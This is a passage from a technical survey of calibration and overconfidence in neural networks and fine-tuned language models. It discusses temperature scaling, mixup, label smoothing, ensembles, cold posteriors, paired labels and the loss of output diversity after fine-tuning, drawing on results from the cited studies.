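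On real data with few classes, one temperature does most of the work. Tao and colleagues, in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, report the NLL against human label distributions. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H it was 0.69 before scaling, 0.29 after fitting one temperature to the human distributions, and 0.27 after fitting a 110-parameter linear map to them. On ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-large went from 1.38 to 0.86 and 0.84. So a single number brought about 95% of the improvement that the much more flexible map brought. They also tried predicting a separate temperature for each input from its logits. Trained on voted labels, this did no better than a single temperature, with a true-label ECE of 4.40 points against 4.29 for the ResNet-50 and 13.1 against 11.6 for DeBERTa on ChaosNLI. (The voted labels may be to blame for that, and not the idea of a separate temperature.)

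The choice of labels used to fit the temperature matters more in language than in images. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted temperatures to single hard labels and to human distributions for nine combinations of network and dataset. The temperature for human distributions was always higher, by a factor of about 1.3 for ResNets on CIFAR-10H and 2.2 to 3.5 for BERT-type models on ChaosNLI. Using the hard-label temperature instead raised the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.003 on the images and by 0.045 to 0.134 on the language items. The language figures probably overstate the effect of the labels, because Dogah also fitted the two temperatures on different items. The hard-label temperature came from a separate validation split, and the other came from half of the ChaosNLI items, which Nie and colleagues had selected for disagreement.

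### Mixup

To blend two training examples and their labels, mixup draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and trains the network on

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two examples and their labels, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.7$, a photograph labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog" become a blended image with a target of 70% cat and 30% dog. Both the partner and $\lambda$ change every time, so the network almost never trains on an original photograph with a target of 100%. Memorising single labels therefore no longer minimises the loss. If overconfidence comes from memorising labels, mixup should make the network much less confident.

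Chidambaram and Ge prove that mixup avoids the failure in their overlapping intervals. Any point in an overlap lies between examples of both classes, so the blends that land there carry both labels, and the best prediction gives each label substantial probability. The expected KL divergence then stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the amount of overlap or the number of classes, though the constant needn't be small. In $d$ dimensions, blends of two points lie on lines, which have no volume, so their proof blends $d+1$ points at a time and adds assumptions about how far apart unrelated classes are.

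Mixup does not account for which photographs are ambiguous, however. The uncertainty in its targets comes from $\lambda$ and the choice of partner, so two clear photographs can produce a 70/30 target, while two blurry ones both labelled "cat" produce a target of 100% cat.

Chidambaram and Ge tested their theory on two Gaussian clouds with the same spread in 300 dimensions. The clouds' centres differ by $\mu$ in every coordinate, so a smaller $\mu$ means more overlap. They trained ResNeXt-50 networks on 4,000 points for 200 epochs, held out 10% of the data to fit a temperature for the ordinary networks, and averaged the results over five runs. The second column is calculated from the distance between the centres.

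| $\mu$ | Best possible accuracy | NLL, ordinary training and temperature scaling | NLL, mixup | NLL, mixup of five points | ECE, ordinary training and temperature scaling | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 3.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 53% | 4.30 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

They read this as confirmation that temperature scaling fails when classes overlap and that mixup works much better. But a well-fitted temperature can't produce the scaled figures. As the temperature rises, any two-class network's predictions approach 50/50 on every input, which gives an NLL of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ whatever the labels are. A temperature that minimises NLL on held-out data should therefore give about 0.69 or less, not 4.30.

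The same thing happens in their image experiments. They paired each class with another and changed a fixed share of the training labels to the partner class. The last column gives the NLL of a uniform guess, which a high enough temperature always reaches.

| Dataset | Labels changed | Ordinary training | With temperature scaling | Mixup | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.21 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
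| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 3.53 | 3.21 | 1.31 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 6.57 | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 6.02 | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 6.97 | 6.38 | 2.98 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.78 | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 25% | 1.84 | 1.68 | 0.85 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 50% | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

Six of the nine temperature-scaled networks do worse than a uniform guess. Chidambaram and Ge followed the procedure of Guo and colleagues, minimising NLL on the held-out data. They don't report the temperatures, but the results in the table suggest that all nine were about 1.1. Scaling lowered the NLL by about 9% in every row. When a network is extremely overconfident, nearly all of its loss comes from wrong answers, and the loss on a wrong answer is roughly the logit gap, so dividing the logits by $T$ divides the loss by about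 $T$. The same temperature is unlikely to be optimal both at a loss of 0.76 and at a loss of 8.78, so the fitting procedure probably stopped close to its starting point.

Chidambaram and Ge instead argue that scaling barely changed the ECE because a temperature large enough to matter wouldn't be optimal for NLL. But the comparison with a uniform guess shows that, in those six rows, such a temperature would have lowered the NLL considerably.

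The tables remain good evidence about unscaled networks. With half the CIFAR-10 labels changed, an ordinary network had an NLL of 6.57 and an ECE of 56 points, compared with 1.77 and 18 points with mixup. Differences in accuracy don't explain this, since on SVHN the ordinary networks had lower test error but still a far higher NLL. The tables can't show that mixup beats temperature scaling. On the most heavily overlapping Gaussians, temperature scaling would probably do better, because a well-fitted temperature gives an NLL of about 0.69 and mixup gave 0.82.

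*On Mixup Training* (2019) found that mixup-trained networks are better calibrated than ordinary ones, and concluded that training on hard labels is probably one cause of overconfidence. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* proves that mixup improves calibration in high-dimensional statistical models, and the improvement grows with model capacity. We would expect this under the memorisation account, because larger models fit single labels more easily.

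Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, found that networks trained with mixup are usually less well calibrated than ordinarily trained ones after a correction such as temperature scaling. Two of them, Wang and Zhang, had earlier made a similar criticism of focal loss. If mixup lowers confidence without regard to which inputs are ambiguous, it can bring average confidence closer to accuracy while blurring the differences between inputs that a later correction depends on.

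Some of the damage from Mixup may come from the blended images themselves. An even blend of a cat photograph and a lorry photograph usually looks like neither to a person. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, prove a lower bound on the probability that a blend has the wrong label. The bound grows with the distance between the two classes and is largest at $\lambda=0.5$. In their tests with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, blending only pairs closer than the median distance gave better calibration than blending only the more distant pairs. They propose blending similar examples strongly and dissimilar ones weakly. Their theory assumes that every input belongs to exactly one class, so it doesn't directly apply to ambiguous inputs. However, blending similar examples is closer to pooling their labels, which is how a network learns a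 70/30 split from single labels.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the hard label with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution over all $K$ classes. If the uniform distribution has weight $a$, the observed label gets probability $1-a+a/K$ and every other label gets $a/K$. With ten classes and $a=0.1$, the observed label gets 91% and each other label gets 1%.

If the network had unlimited labels for each input, the best prediction would follow from the same proof as for NLL, with the smoothed target in place of the label distribution:

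$$(1-a)\,p(k\mid x)+\frac{a}{K}$$

Even with perfect data, label smoothing would give the wrong probabilities. The blurry photograph would get 64% cat and 28% dog instead of 70% and 30%, and a clear photograph of a cat would get 91% cat instead of 100%.

With label smoothing and one label per photograph, the loss is lowest when the network gives the observed label 91%, whether or not anyone would disagree with that label. Smoothing removes the incentive for the logit gap to grow without limit, since the best gap is about 4.5. But the network can still memorise which label it saw. It would then be 91% confident on every photograph, but right 58% of the time on ambiguous ones and always right on clear ones. Its expected NLL on a new label for an ambiguous photograph would be 1.99, compared with 2.86 for a network that gives the observed label 99% and splits the last 1% evenly, and 0.61 for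 one that predicts the label distribution.

A developer could raise $a$ until the two errors cancel. In the test set that is half clear and half ambiguous, the memorising network is right 79% of the time overall, and $a=0.23$ would bring its confidence to 79% on every photograph. Its ECE would be zero, but it would be 21 points underconfident on every clear photograph and 49 points overconfident about "dog" on each ambiguous photograph where it had memorised that label.

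Label smoothing also makes it harder to tell correct predictions from wrong ones by their confidence. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that give no answer when their confidence is low. They trained networks on ImageNet and on street scenes, changing only the amount of smoothing, and found that stronger smoothing made selective classification worse. When they allowed an error rate of at most 1% on the ImageNet images that a network answered, the smoothed networks could answer almost none.

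Their explanation comes from the gradient. Let $p$ be the true probability that the network's top class is right. On average, smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

$$a\left(p-\frac1K\right)$$

For $a=0.1$ and ten classes this is 0.09 when the prediction is certain to be right, 0.06 when it is right 70% of the time, and $-0.01$ when it is certain to be wrong. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most for the predictions most likely to be right, and slightly raises it for those most likely to be wrong. Xia and colleagues found that normalising the logits after training recovers the lost performance.

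### Squared error

Another option is to replace negative log-likelihood with squared error. If "cat" is $+1$ and "dog" is $-1$, the output that minimises the expected squared error is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability of "cat". For the blurry photograph, this is 0.4. The best output is always finite, but for an example with a single "cat" label it is still $+1$, which means a 100% probability of "cat".

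Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers*, prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error and an L2 penalty, recover the true label probabilities as the amount of data grows, provided that the number of input dimensions stays fixed. They present this as an advantage over NLL, but Ji, Li and Telgarsky proved that networks with one hidden layer also recover the true probabilities with NLL if training stops early. The L2 penalty in the first proof and early stopping in the second keep the network from fitting each label separately, and this seems to matter more than the choice of loss.

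### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. This should work well on new inputs if, as Nakkiran and Bansal found, each interpolating network behaves like one draw from the label distribution. If ten networks draw independently, about seven will be nearly certain that the blurry photograph shows a cat and about three that it shows a dog, so their average will be close to 70/30.

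If each network in an ensemble assigns probability 1 to the label it drew, the average of $M$ networks has an expected squared error of $0.21/M$, which is 0.21 for one network and 0.026 for eight. All eight still agree about 6% of the time, and the ensemble is then as overconfident as a single network.

Averaging the networks requires independent draws, but the draws are not independent on the training photographs. Every network memorises the same stored label, so the average is as certain as each member. Attri and Guth's twenty networks likewise agreed on the training images and disagreed on new ones.

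Training each network in an ensemble on a different sample of the training set helps only partly. Suppose each network trains on a random resample that contains any given photograph with probability 63%, and a blurry photograph has the observed label "dog" when the true probability of that label is 30%. The 63% of networks that trained on the photograph predict "dog", and so do 30% of the others, so the average probability of "dog" is about 74%. To estimate the label distribution of a training photograph, a developer would have to average only the networks that did not train on it.

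Ensembles also make it hard to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because networks can disagree when the label itself is ambiguous. If each network makes one draw from a 70/30 distribution, the variance between them is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, exactly the aleatoric variance of the label. Developers often take this disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. But a larger training set with one label per example would not make the networks agree about the blurry photograph, because people disagree about it too.

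The disagreement within an ensemble can also underestimate its error when the networks share a mistake. Johnson and colleagues compared the disagreement within an ensemble of eight networks with its real squared error on CIFAR-10H, using the answers of more than 50 people per image as the true probabilities. The disagreement predicted an error of 0.014, but the real error was 0.053. In a harder version, with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each image, the prediction was still 0.014 but the real error rose to 0.148. Their networks had trained on several people's labels per image, so this experiment doesn't test whether ensembles repair memorised single labels.

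Shared mistakes also limit the use of agreement as a measure of accuracy. Let $\bar h_k$ be the share of networks that choose label $k$ for an input. Two networks chosen at random agree with probability $\sum_k\bar h_k^2$, and a random network matches a new label with probability $\sum_k\bar h_k\,p_k$. If the ensemble is calibrated, $p_k$ averages to $\bar h_k$ over all inputs with the same shares, so the two probabilities are equal on average. This may be why Nakkiran and Bansal found agreement and accuracy so close. But agreement is then a good estimate of accuracy only if the ensemble is already calibrated, and checking that takes labelled data.

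### Bayesian averaging and cold posteriors

Bayesian methods also average over many networks, but they weight each setting of the parameters $w$ by how well it explains the labels and by a prior, which states how plausible the setting was before any data. The resulting weights are the posterior:

$$p_\tau(w\mid \text{data})\propto p(w)\prod_i \hat p_w(y_i\mid x_i)^{1/\tau}$$

With $\tau=1$ this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. With $\tau$ below one, the posterior is "cold" and concentrates on the weights that fit the training labels best. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the best-fitting networks remain.

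Cold posteriors often predict better than the standard posterior ($\tau=1$), even though $\tau=1$ should be best if the assumptions of Bayesian theory are right. *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2024) found that the coldest temperature often gave the best test accuracy, and that where a warmer temperature improved calibration, it reduced accuracy. The paper used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around a trained network.

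The assumption about label noise can explain much of this. Raising the likelihood to the power $1/\tau$ is the same as treating each label as if it had been recorded $1/\tau$ times. At $\tau=0.1$, one "cat" label counts as ten labellers all saying "cat". This does no harm when the photograph is clear, because ten labellers would have agreed anyway, but it creates false certainty when the photograph is ambiguous.

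A calculation for one photograph, treated on its own with a uniform prior on the probability of "cat", shows the trade-off. After one "cat" label, the posterior mean probability of "cat" is $(1+1/\tau)/(2+1/\tau)$. The last two columns of the table give the expected NLL on a second label.

| $\tau$ | Confidence in the observed label | NLL, clear photograph | NLL, 70/30 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
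| 1 | 67% | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.95 |

Among these three, $\tau=0.01$ is best if fewer than about 8% of the photographs are ambiguous, and $\tau=1$ is best if more than about 44% are. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are clear, so a cold posterior should do well on them. Labels chosen by vote also favor a cold posterior, because a unanimous vote of five people provides as much evidence as five labels.

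On this view, a cold posterior corrects a prior that assigns too much probability to disagreement, so it should stop helping on datasets where people disagree a lot. It would also bring back overconfidence on the minority of inputs that are ambiguous, because it fits their single labels nearly as closely as ordinary training does. Under real priors, predictions for similar photographs are correlated, so the figures in the table are only a guide.

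### Two labels per input

With one label per input, nobody can tell whether a prediction of 85% cat is right for each photograph or only on average. Johnson and colleagues solve this by collecting two independent labels for each input and training the network to predict the pair.

A network that gives 85% cat to every photograph in the half-clear, half-ambiguous test set is off by 15 points on each one. Both labels are "cat" for every clear photograph and for 49% of the ambiguous ones, which is 74.5% of the total. If every photograph had a true probability of 85%, both labels would be "cat" for $0.85^2=72.25\%$ of them. The difference of 0.0225 equals the network's squared error on each photograph, $0.15^2$.

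A network trained on pairs can learn this excess. Johnson and colleagues describe it as letting the network cheat, because it sees one person's answer before predicting the other's. If it already knows the label distribution, the first answer tells it nothing new. In the example, the first "cat" makes a clear photograph more likely, so the probability that the second label is also "cat" rises from 85% to 87.6%. The estimated variance of the true probability around the prediction is

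$$\hat V(y\mid x)=\hat p(y\mid x)\,\big[\hat p(y\mid y,x)-\hat p(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ is the probability of $y$ as the second answer after $y$ as the first. For "cat" it is $0.85\times0.0265=0.0225$. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network is calibrated on pairs, $\hat V$ equals the average squared error among the inputs that the network can't tell apart.

They tested this on CIFAR-10H with a symmetric output of ten by ten classes. The ensemble had predicted an error of 0.014 when the real error was 0.053. An ordinary network trained on pairs predicted 0.052, and its real error was 0.068. A variant with a Gaussian-process output layer predicted 0.054, and its real error was 0.052. On the harder version with scrambled images, the ordinary network predicted 0.134 against a real error of 0.154, and the Gaussian-process variant predicted 0.153 against 0.150. Top-class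 accuracy was about the same as for networks trained on the two labels as separate examples.

Training on pairs doesn't stop memorisation, though, because the loss for a training pair is lowest when the network is certain of that pair. If both labels for the blurry photograph are "cat", which happens 49% of the time, a network that memorises the pair outputs 100% cat and an estimated variance of zero. If the labels differ, it outputs 50/50, and given that one label is "cat", it predicts with certainty that the other is "dog". The estimated variance is then $0.5\times(0-0.5)=-0.25$, but a variance can't be negative. Johnson and colleagues observed negative estimates, attributed them to overfitting on a small dataset, and added a penalty to discourage them.

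Held-out pairs avoid this difficulty, and they work for any network, including one trained on single labels. Code "cat" as 1 and "dog" as 0, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two independent labels for an input with true probability $p$ and prediction $\hat p$. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)\big]=(p-\hat p)^2$$

When each example has two labels, the average product of the network's errors on them equals its squared error against the true probability $p$. The label variance, $p(1-p)$, which inflates the Brier score when there is only one label, drops out because the two labels vary independently. For a network that gives the blurry photographs a 99% probability of cat, the average product is 0.084, the square of its 0.29 error. Johnson and colleagues use this identity to build confidence intervals for the true probability from a miscalibrated two-class network. With single labels,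 this is known to be impossible without assumptions about the data. The intervals hold on average over inputs, not for each input.

They also trained a small language model from scratch on requests about the digits of $\pi$, where the number of possible answers is very large. Each request came with two randomly phrased true answers. A low probability for an answer such as "That is 4" could mean that there are many ways to phrase the truth, or that the model has not learned the digit. Suppose a model that has learned the digit is 4 gives this phrasing 20%. After it is shown the same answer from someone else, it still gives 20%. A model that has not learned the digit gives the phrasing 2% before it is shown that answer and 20% after. The ratio of the probability before to the probability after is 1 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. The chance that the answer is false is at most one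 minus this ratio.

Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, and the share of false statements was generally a little below the bound. Some ratios were above one, which a calibrated model would never produce, and a few malformed answers had ratios of ten thousand or more. Johnson and colleagues advise rejecting answers whose ratio is far from one in either direction. With this rule, the model could give more answers, with a smaller share of them false, than with filters based only on its probabilities.

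## Language models fine-tuned on one answer per prompt

Johnson and colleagues trained their model on two answers to every request about the digits of $\pi$, but developers usually fine-tune a language model on one answer per prompt. This gives the model the same incentive as a classifier trained on one label per photograph.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the input is the text so far, the classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and a softmax gives each one a probability. Training minimises the NLL of the token that came next in the training text, so when each prompt has only one answer in the training data, the loss is lowest when the model gives every token in that answer a probability of 1.

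Errors in token probabilities compound over a whole answer. Suppose a training answer contains ten points at which a good writer would choose the same word as the training answer 70% of the time. A model that matches good writers repeats all ten choices about 3% of the time, while a model that gives each of those words a probability of 99% repeats them all about 90% of the time.

### Mixed supervision from similar prompts

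In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Long passages rarely recur word for word, but similar ones do, with different continuations. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a model with seven billion parameters that trained on about six trillion tokens. That is more than 800 tokens per parameter, so the model has little room to store each continuation separately and has to pool those of similar passages.

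Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains on pairs of a prompt and a reference answer, with far fewer examples and often several passes over them. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, argue that prompts which paraphrase each other can still supply mixed supervision, because each brings its own answer. They also work out when it is worth collecting several answers to the same prompt. For a fixed model, $N$ prompts and $K$ answers per prompt, the variance of the training loss is

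$$\frac{V_x}{N}+\frac{V_{y\mid x}}{NK}$$

where $V_x$ measures how much the loss varies between prompts and $V_{y\mid x}$ how much it varies between answers to one prompt. More answers shrink only the second term. If a new prompt costs $C_p$ and another answer costs $C_r$, the best number of answers per prompt is $\sqrt{(V_{y\mid x}/V_x)(C_p/C_r)}$. With prompts ten times as expensive as answers, that is about three for a dataset of programming problems and about one for a dataset of dialogues.

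They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one or two randomly chosen answers per prompt. The second answer lowered the loss on held-out answers by 10% on the programming problems, but by 1% to 3% on three other datasets. In another test with seven models and up to 16 answers per prompt, every model's loss fell with each increase in the number of answers. However, a model with 16 answers per prompt also trains on 16 times as many examples as a model with one.

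The paraphrase experiment holds the number of examples fixed in its middle three rows.

| Training data for each question | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one answer | 1.691 |
| One prompt, four answers | 1.622 |
| Four paraphrased prompts, four distinct answers | 1.616 |
| Four paraphrased prompts, four near-identical answers | 1.630 |
| Four paraphrased prompts, four answers to each | 1.566 |

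Amin and colleagues conclude that paraphrased prompts replace extra answers only when the answers are distinct. But near-identical answers produced about four fifths as much improvement as distinct ones, so most of the gain probably came from more varied wording or more training examples.

### Output variety before and after fine-tuning

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers. They measured how much a model's responses to the same prompt overlap in words and phrases, from 0 to 100, and had another language model score the quality of the responses from 0 to 5. The table gives averages over the six models for two sets of prompts, one asking for story continuations and one for short pieces of writing under constraints.

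| Training | Overlap, stories | Overlap, constrained writing | Quality, constrained writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.9 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| NLL | 23.4 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning with NLL made the responses better but much more alike in all but one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt set. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories. That model had already gone through other training after pretraining.

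A model's responses can become more similar without the model becoming overconfident. For example, a model that stops writing incoherent stories also becomes less varied. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning generally lowers token-level uncertainty, but that longer responses then tend to become more informative instead of more repetitive. *TMS* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on single reference solutions to mathematics problems made the first attempt more accurate and sharply reduced the entropy of the final answers. Since such problems usually have one right answer, some of that reduction is desirable.

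Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo 3 checkpoints after each training stage. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity by how much the responses differed in meaning. The "Think" and "Instruct" versions went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. "RL-Zero" went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

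| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both versions that used it, but the size of the loss depended on the data. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on answers from more varied sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Both used supervised fine-tuning, so the similarity of the training answers seems to matter a lot. A model that learned the style of the two source models perfectly would also become less varied, even if it memorised no answers.

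Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct responses, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

### Losses that preserve variety

GEM, focal loss and TOFU all weaken the push towards certainty. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that, up to a constant factor, GEM has the same gradient as NLL computed on the model's logits divided by a number $\beta$ below one. The model then generates text with its original logits. If $\beta=0.7$ and training has raised the stored token's probability under the divided logits to 99% in a two-way choice, those logits differ by 4.6 and the original logits by 3.2, so the model generates the stored token with probability 96%. In effect, the developer chooses a temperature before training instead of after it.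 Certainty still minimises the loss on a single answer, but fine-tuning usually stops well before the model reaches certainty.

TOFU multiplies GEM's gradient by the focal loss factor, which is close to zero for tokens that the model already predicts well. Its responses were about as varied as they were before fine-tuning on stories, and their quality was slightly lower than with NLL. λ-PR skips well-predicted tokens and gives little weight to very unlikely ones. It produced the most varied responses, but their quality was lower than before fine-tuning.

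On mathematics, TOFU increased the chance that at least one of several attempts was right, but sometimes made the average attempt considerably less accurate. For Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the chance of at least one right answer rose from 81.7% with NLL to 88.0% with TOFU, while the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. On a harder set, the same model's chance of at least one right answer rose by nearly eight points, and its average success rate fell by less than one. Accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions stayed about the same, and models with safeguards did not become more likely to comply with harmful requests.

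Other methods try to add variety only where it is useful. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) add a reward for entropy at selected tokens. After later reinforcement learning, two models fine-tuned this way scored on average 2.06 and 1.20 points higher across eight mathematics benchmarks than models fine-tuned with NLL. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that encouraging entropy at every token didn't improve the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts. Its method instead raises entropy only at tokens where it is already high.

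Training on more answers per prompt helps only if the answers vary in the way people's answers do. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains on several rewordings of the same answer, which teaches a model that an answer can be phrased in many ways but not how often people would give a different answer.

### Questions with known answer frequencies

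The right amount of variety in a model's answers depends on the question, so variety alone can't show whether the model's probabilities are right. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used three large opinion surveys in which many people answered the same questions. Each training example paired a question and a demographic group with one respondent's answer as the target.

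They divided the probability that two answers drawn from the model agree by the probability that two people in the group agree. For a question that splits people 70/30, two people agree 58% of the time, which is also how often a memorised label matches a new one. A model that is certain of one answer always agrees with itself, so its ratio is $1/0.58=1.72$. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do. The table shows median ratios on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, for models trained for three passes over the training data.

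| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest ratio at any training size | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |

Small training sets could make things worse. The smaller Qwen model's answers started out as varied as people's and became much too uniform before the model recovered. With early stopping, all four models were within 10% of the right ratio on all three surveys once they had about 3,000 training examples.

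This is good evidence that training on one answer per prompt doesn't always cause overconfidence. The evaluation on the General Social Survey covered 18,270 combinations of question and group, and 3,000 training examples can include at most a sixth of them, so the models must have pooled answers across similar prompts. Fine-tuning also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and may have made it harder to fit each answer separately.

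A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right probabilities, since a model that reverses a 70/30 split also gets 1. But the median total variation distance between the model's distribution and the people's also fell, from 32–76 points before fine-tuning to 6–11 points with the largest training sets.

Skobelev and colleagues also explain why small training sets can push the ratio either way. Let $p$ be the true distribution, $C(p)$ the probability that two draws from it agree, and $b$ the gap between the average prediction of many trained models and $p$. The average ratio is then

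$$1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\text{variance between models}+\|b\|^2+2\,p^\top b\Big]$$

If each model puts all its probability on one random draw from a 70/30 distribution, the average prediction is correct, so $b=0$. The variance is $2\times0.21=0.42$, which raises the probability of agreement from 0.58 to 1. Memorising single answers is therefore an extreme case of the variance term. The last term can be negative, for example when a model starts out spreading its probability too widely.

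They measured these terms with small models trained on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one experiment they fine-tuned 100 models, each on a separate sample of 500 sequences. The average ratio was about 4.5. Variance between models added 3.9 to it, and the other two terms together were slightly negative. The models also differed in their initial weights and the order of their training examples, so the variance doesn't come only from which sequences each one saw.

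Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, asked 12 models for random numbers from named distributions, such as a Poisson distribution with a given average. Before fine-tuning, the models' token probabilities were often far from the target. They then fine-tuned each model in two ways, once with the exact probability of every next token and once with ordinary NLL on 16 newly drawn answers per prompt in each of two passes. In the typical model, both methods reduced the error on unfamiliar kinds of distribution by a factor of two to four.

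So plain NLL can teach a model the right probabilities if each prompt comes with many different answers, as it did for the networks that Peterson and colleagues trained on newly drawn human labels. The training also carried over to requests such as naming a random city. When Gemma 3 27B answered such prompts 100 times, the share of distinct answers rose from 6% to 30% after training on drawn answers, and to 40% after training on exact probabilities. But both methods reduced the share for the two Llama models, and many models got worse at arithmetic reasoning.

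Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models on prompts with many valid answers. The models gave most of the probability to a few valid tokens and ranked the other valid tokens lower, mixed in with invalid ones. A higher temperature therefore makes invalid tokens more likely too. Cutting off the lower-ranked tokens also removes valid ones, and these losses multiply with each step. If a cutoff removes 20% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 1% remain.

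None of these experiments isolates memorising a single answer per prompt as the cause of overconfidence in language models. Baldelli and colleagues trained no models on a single fixed answer per prompt, Amin and colleagues changed the number of examples along with the number of answers, and Skobelev and colleagues varied the amount of data but trained for at most three passes. A direct test would train two sets of models on the same prompts for the same number of steps, one with a single fixed answer per prompt and the other with a newly drawn answer at each pass, as Liu and colleagues did with faces. It would compare token probabilities with known frequencies after each pass, on both training prompts and new ones.

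### Preference and reward training

Preference training can narrow a model's outputs even with unlimited data. Skobelev and colleagues give the standard result for training that maximises a reward $r$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the starting model splits its probability 70/30 between two acceptable answers, and the more common one has a reward that is higher by 1. With $\beta=0.25$, the optimal model gives that answer 99% probability. Collecting more preferences makes the reward estimate more precise but does not change the 99%. With NLL, training on more answers would bring the model back to 70/30. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes the same tendency in reinforcement learning, where a model converges on a few high-reward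 responses even if many others would score about as well.

Reward training doesn't always reduce diversity much, since the RL-Zero models kept 93% of theirs. On GSM8K, however, reinforcement learning lowered the Instruct version's diversity by 37% of the pretrained model's level, probably because the reward favoured the most reliable way of solving the problems.

The two causes can also occur together. Developers often generate several answers, keep the one with the highest reward and fine-tune on it with NLL. Amin and colleagues prove that this can concentrate training on whichever kind of answer dominates the highest rewards as the number of generated answers grows. When this happens, the kept answer resembles a label chosen by vote.

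### Confidence in words

A model's stated confidence, such as "I'm 95% sure", is part of the text it generates and can disagree with its token probabilities. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles with too little information to settle the answer, such as which of three boxes contains a pencil. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it could use words like "might", 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. The puzzles were the same, so the response format caused the difference.

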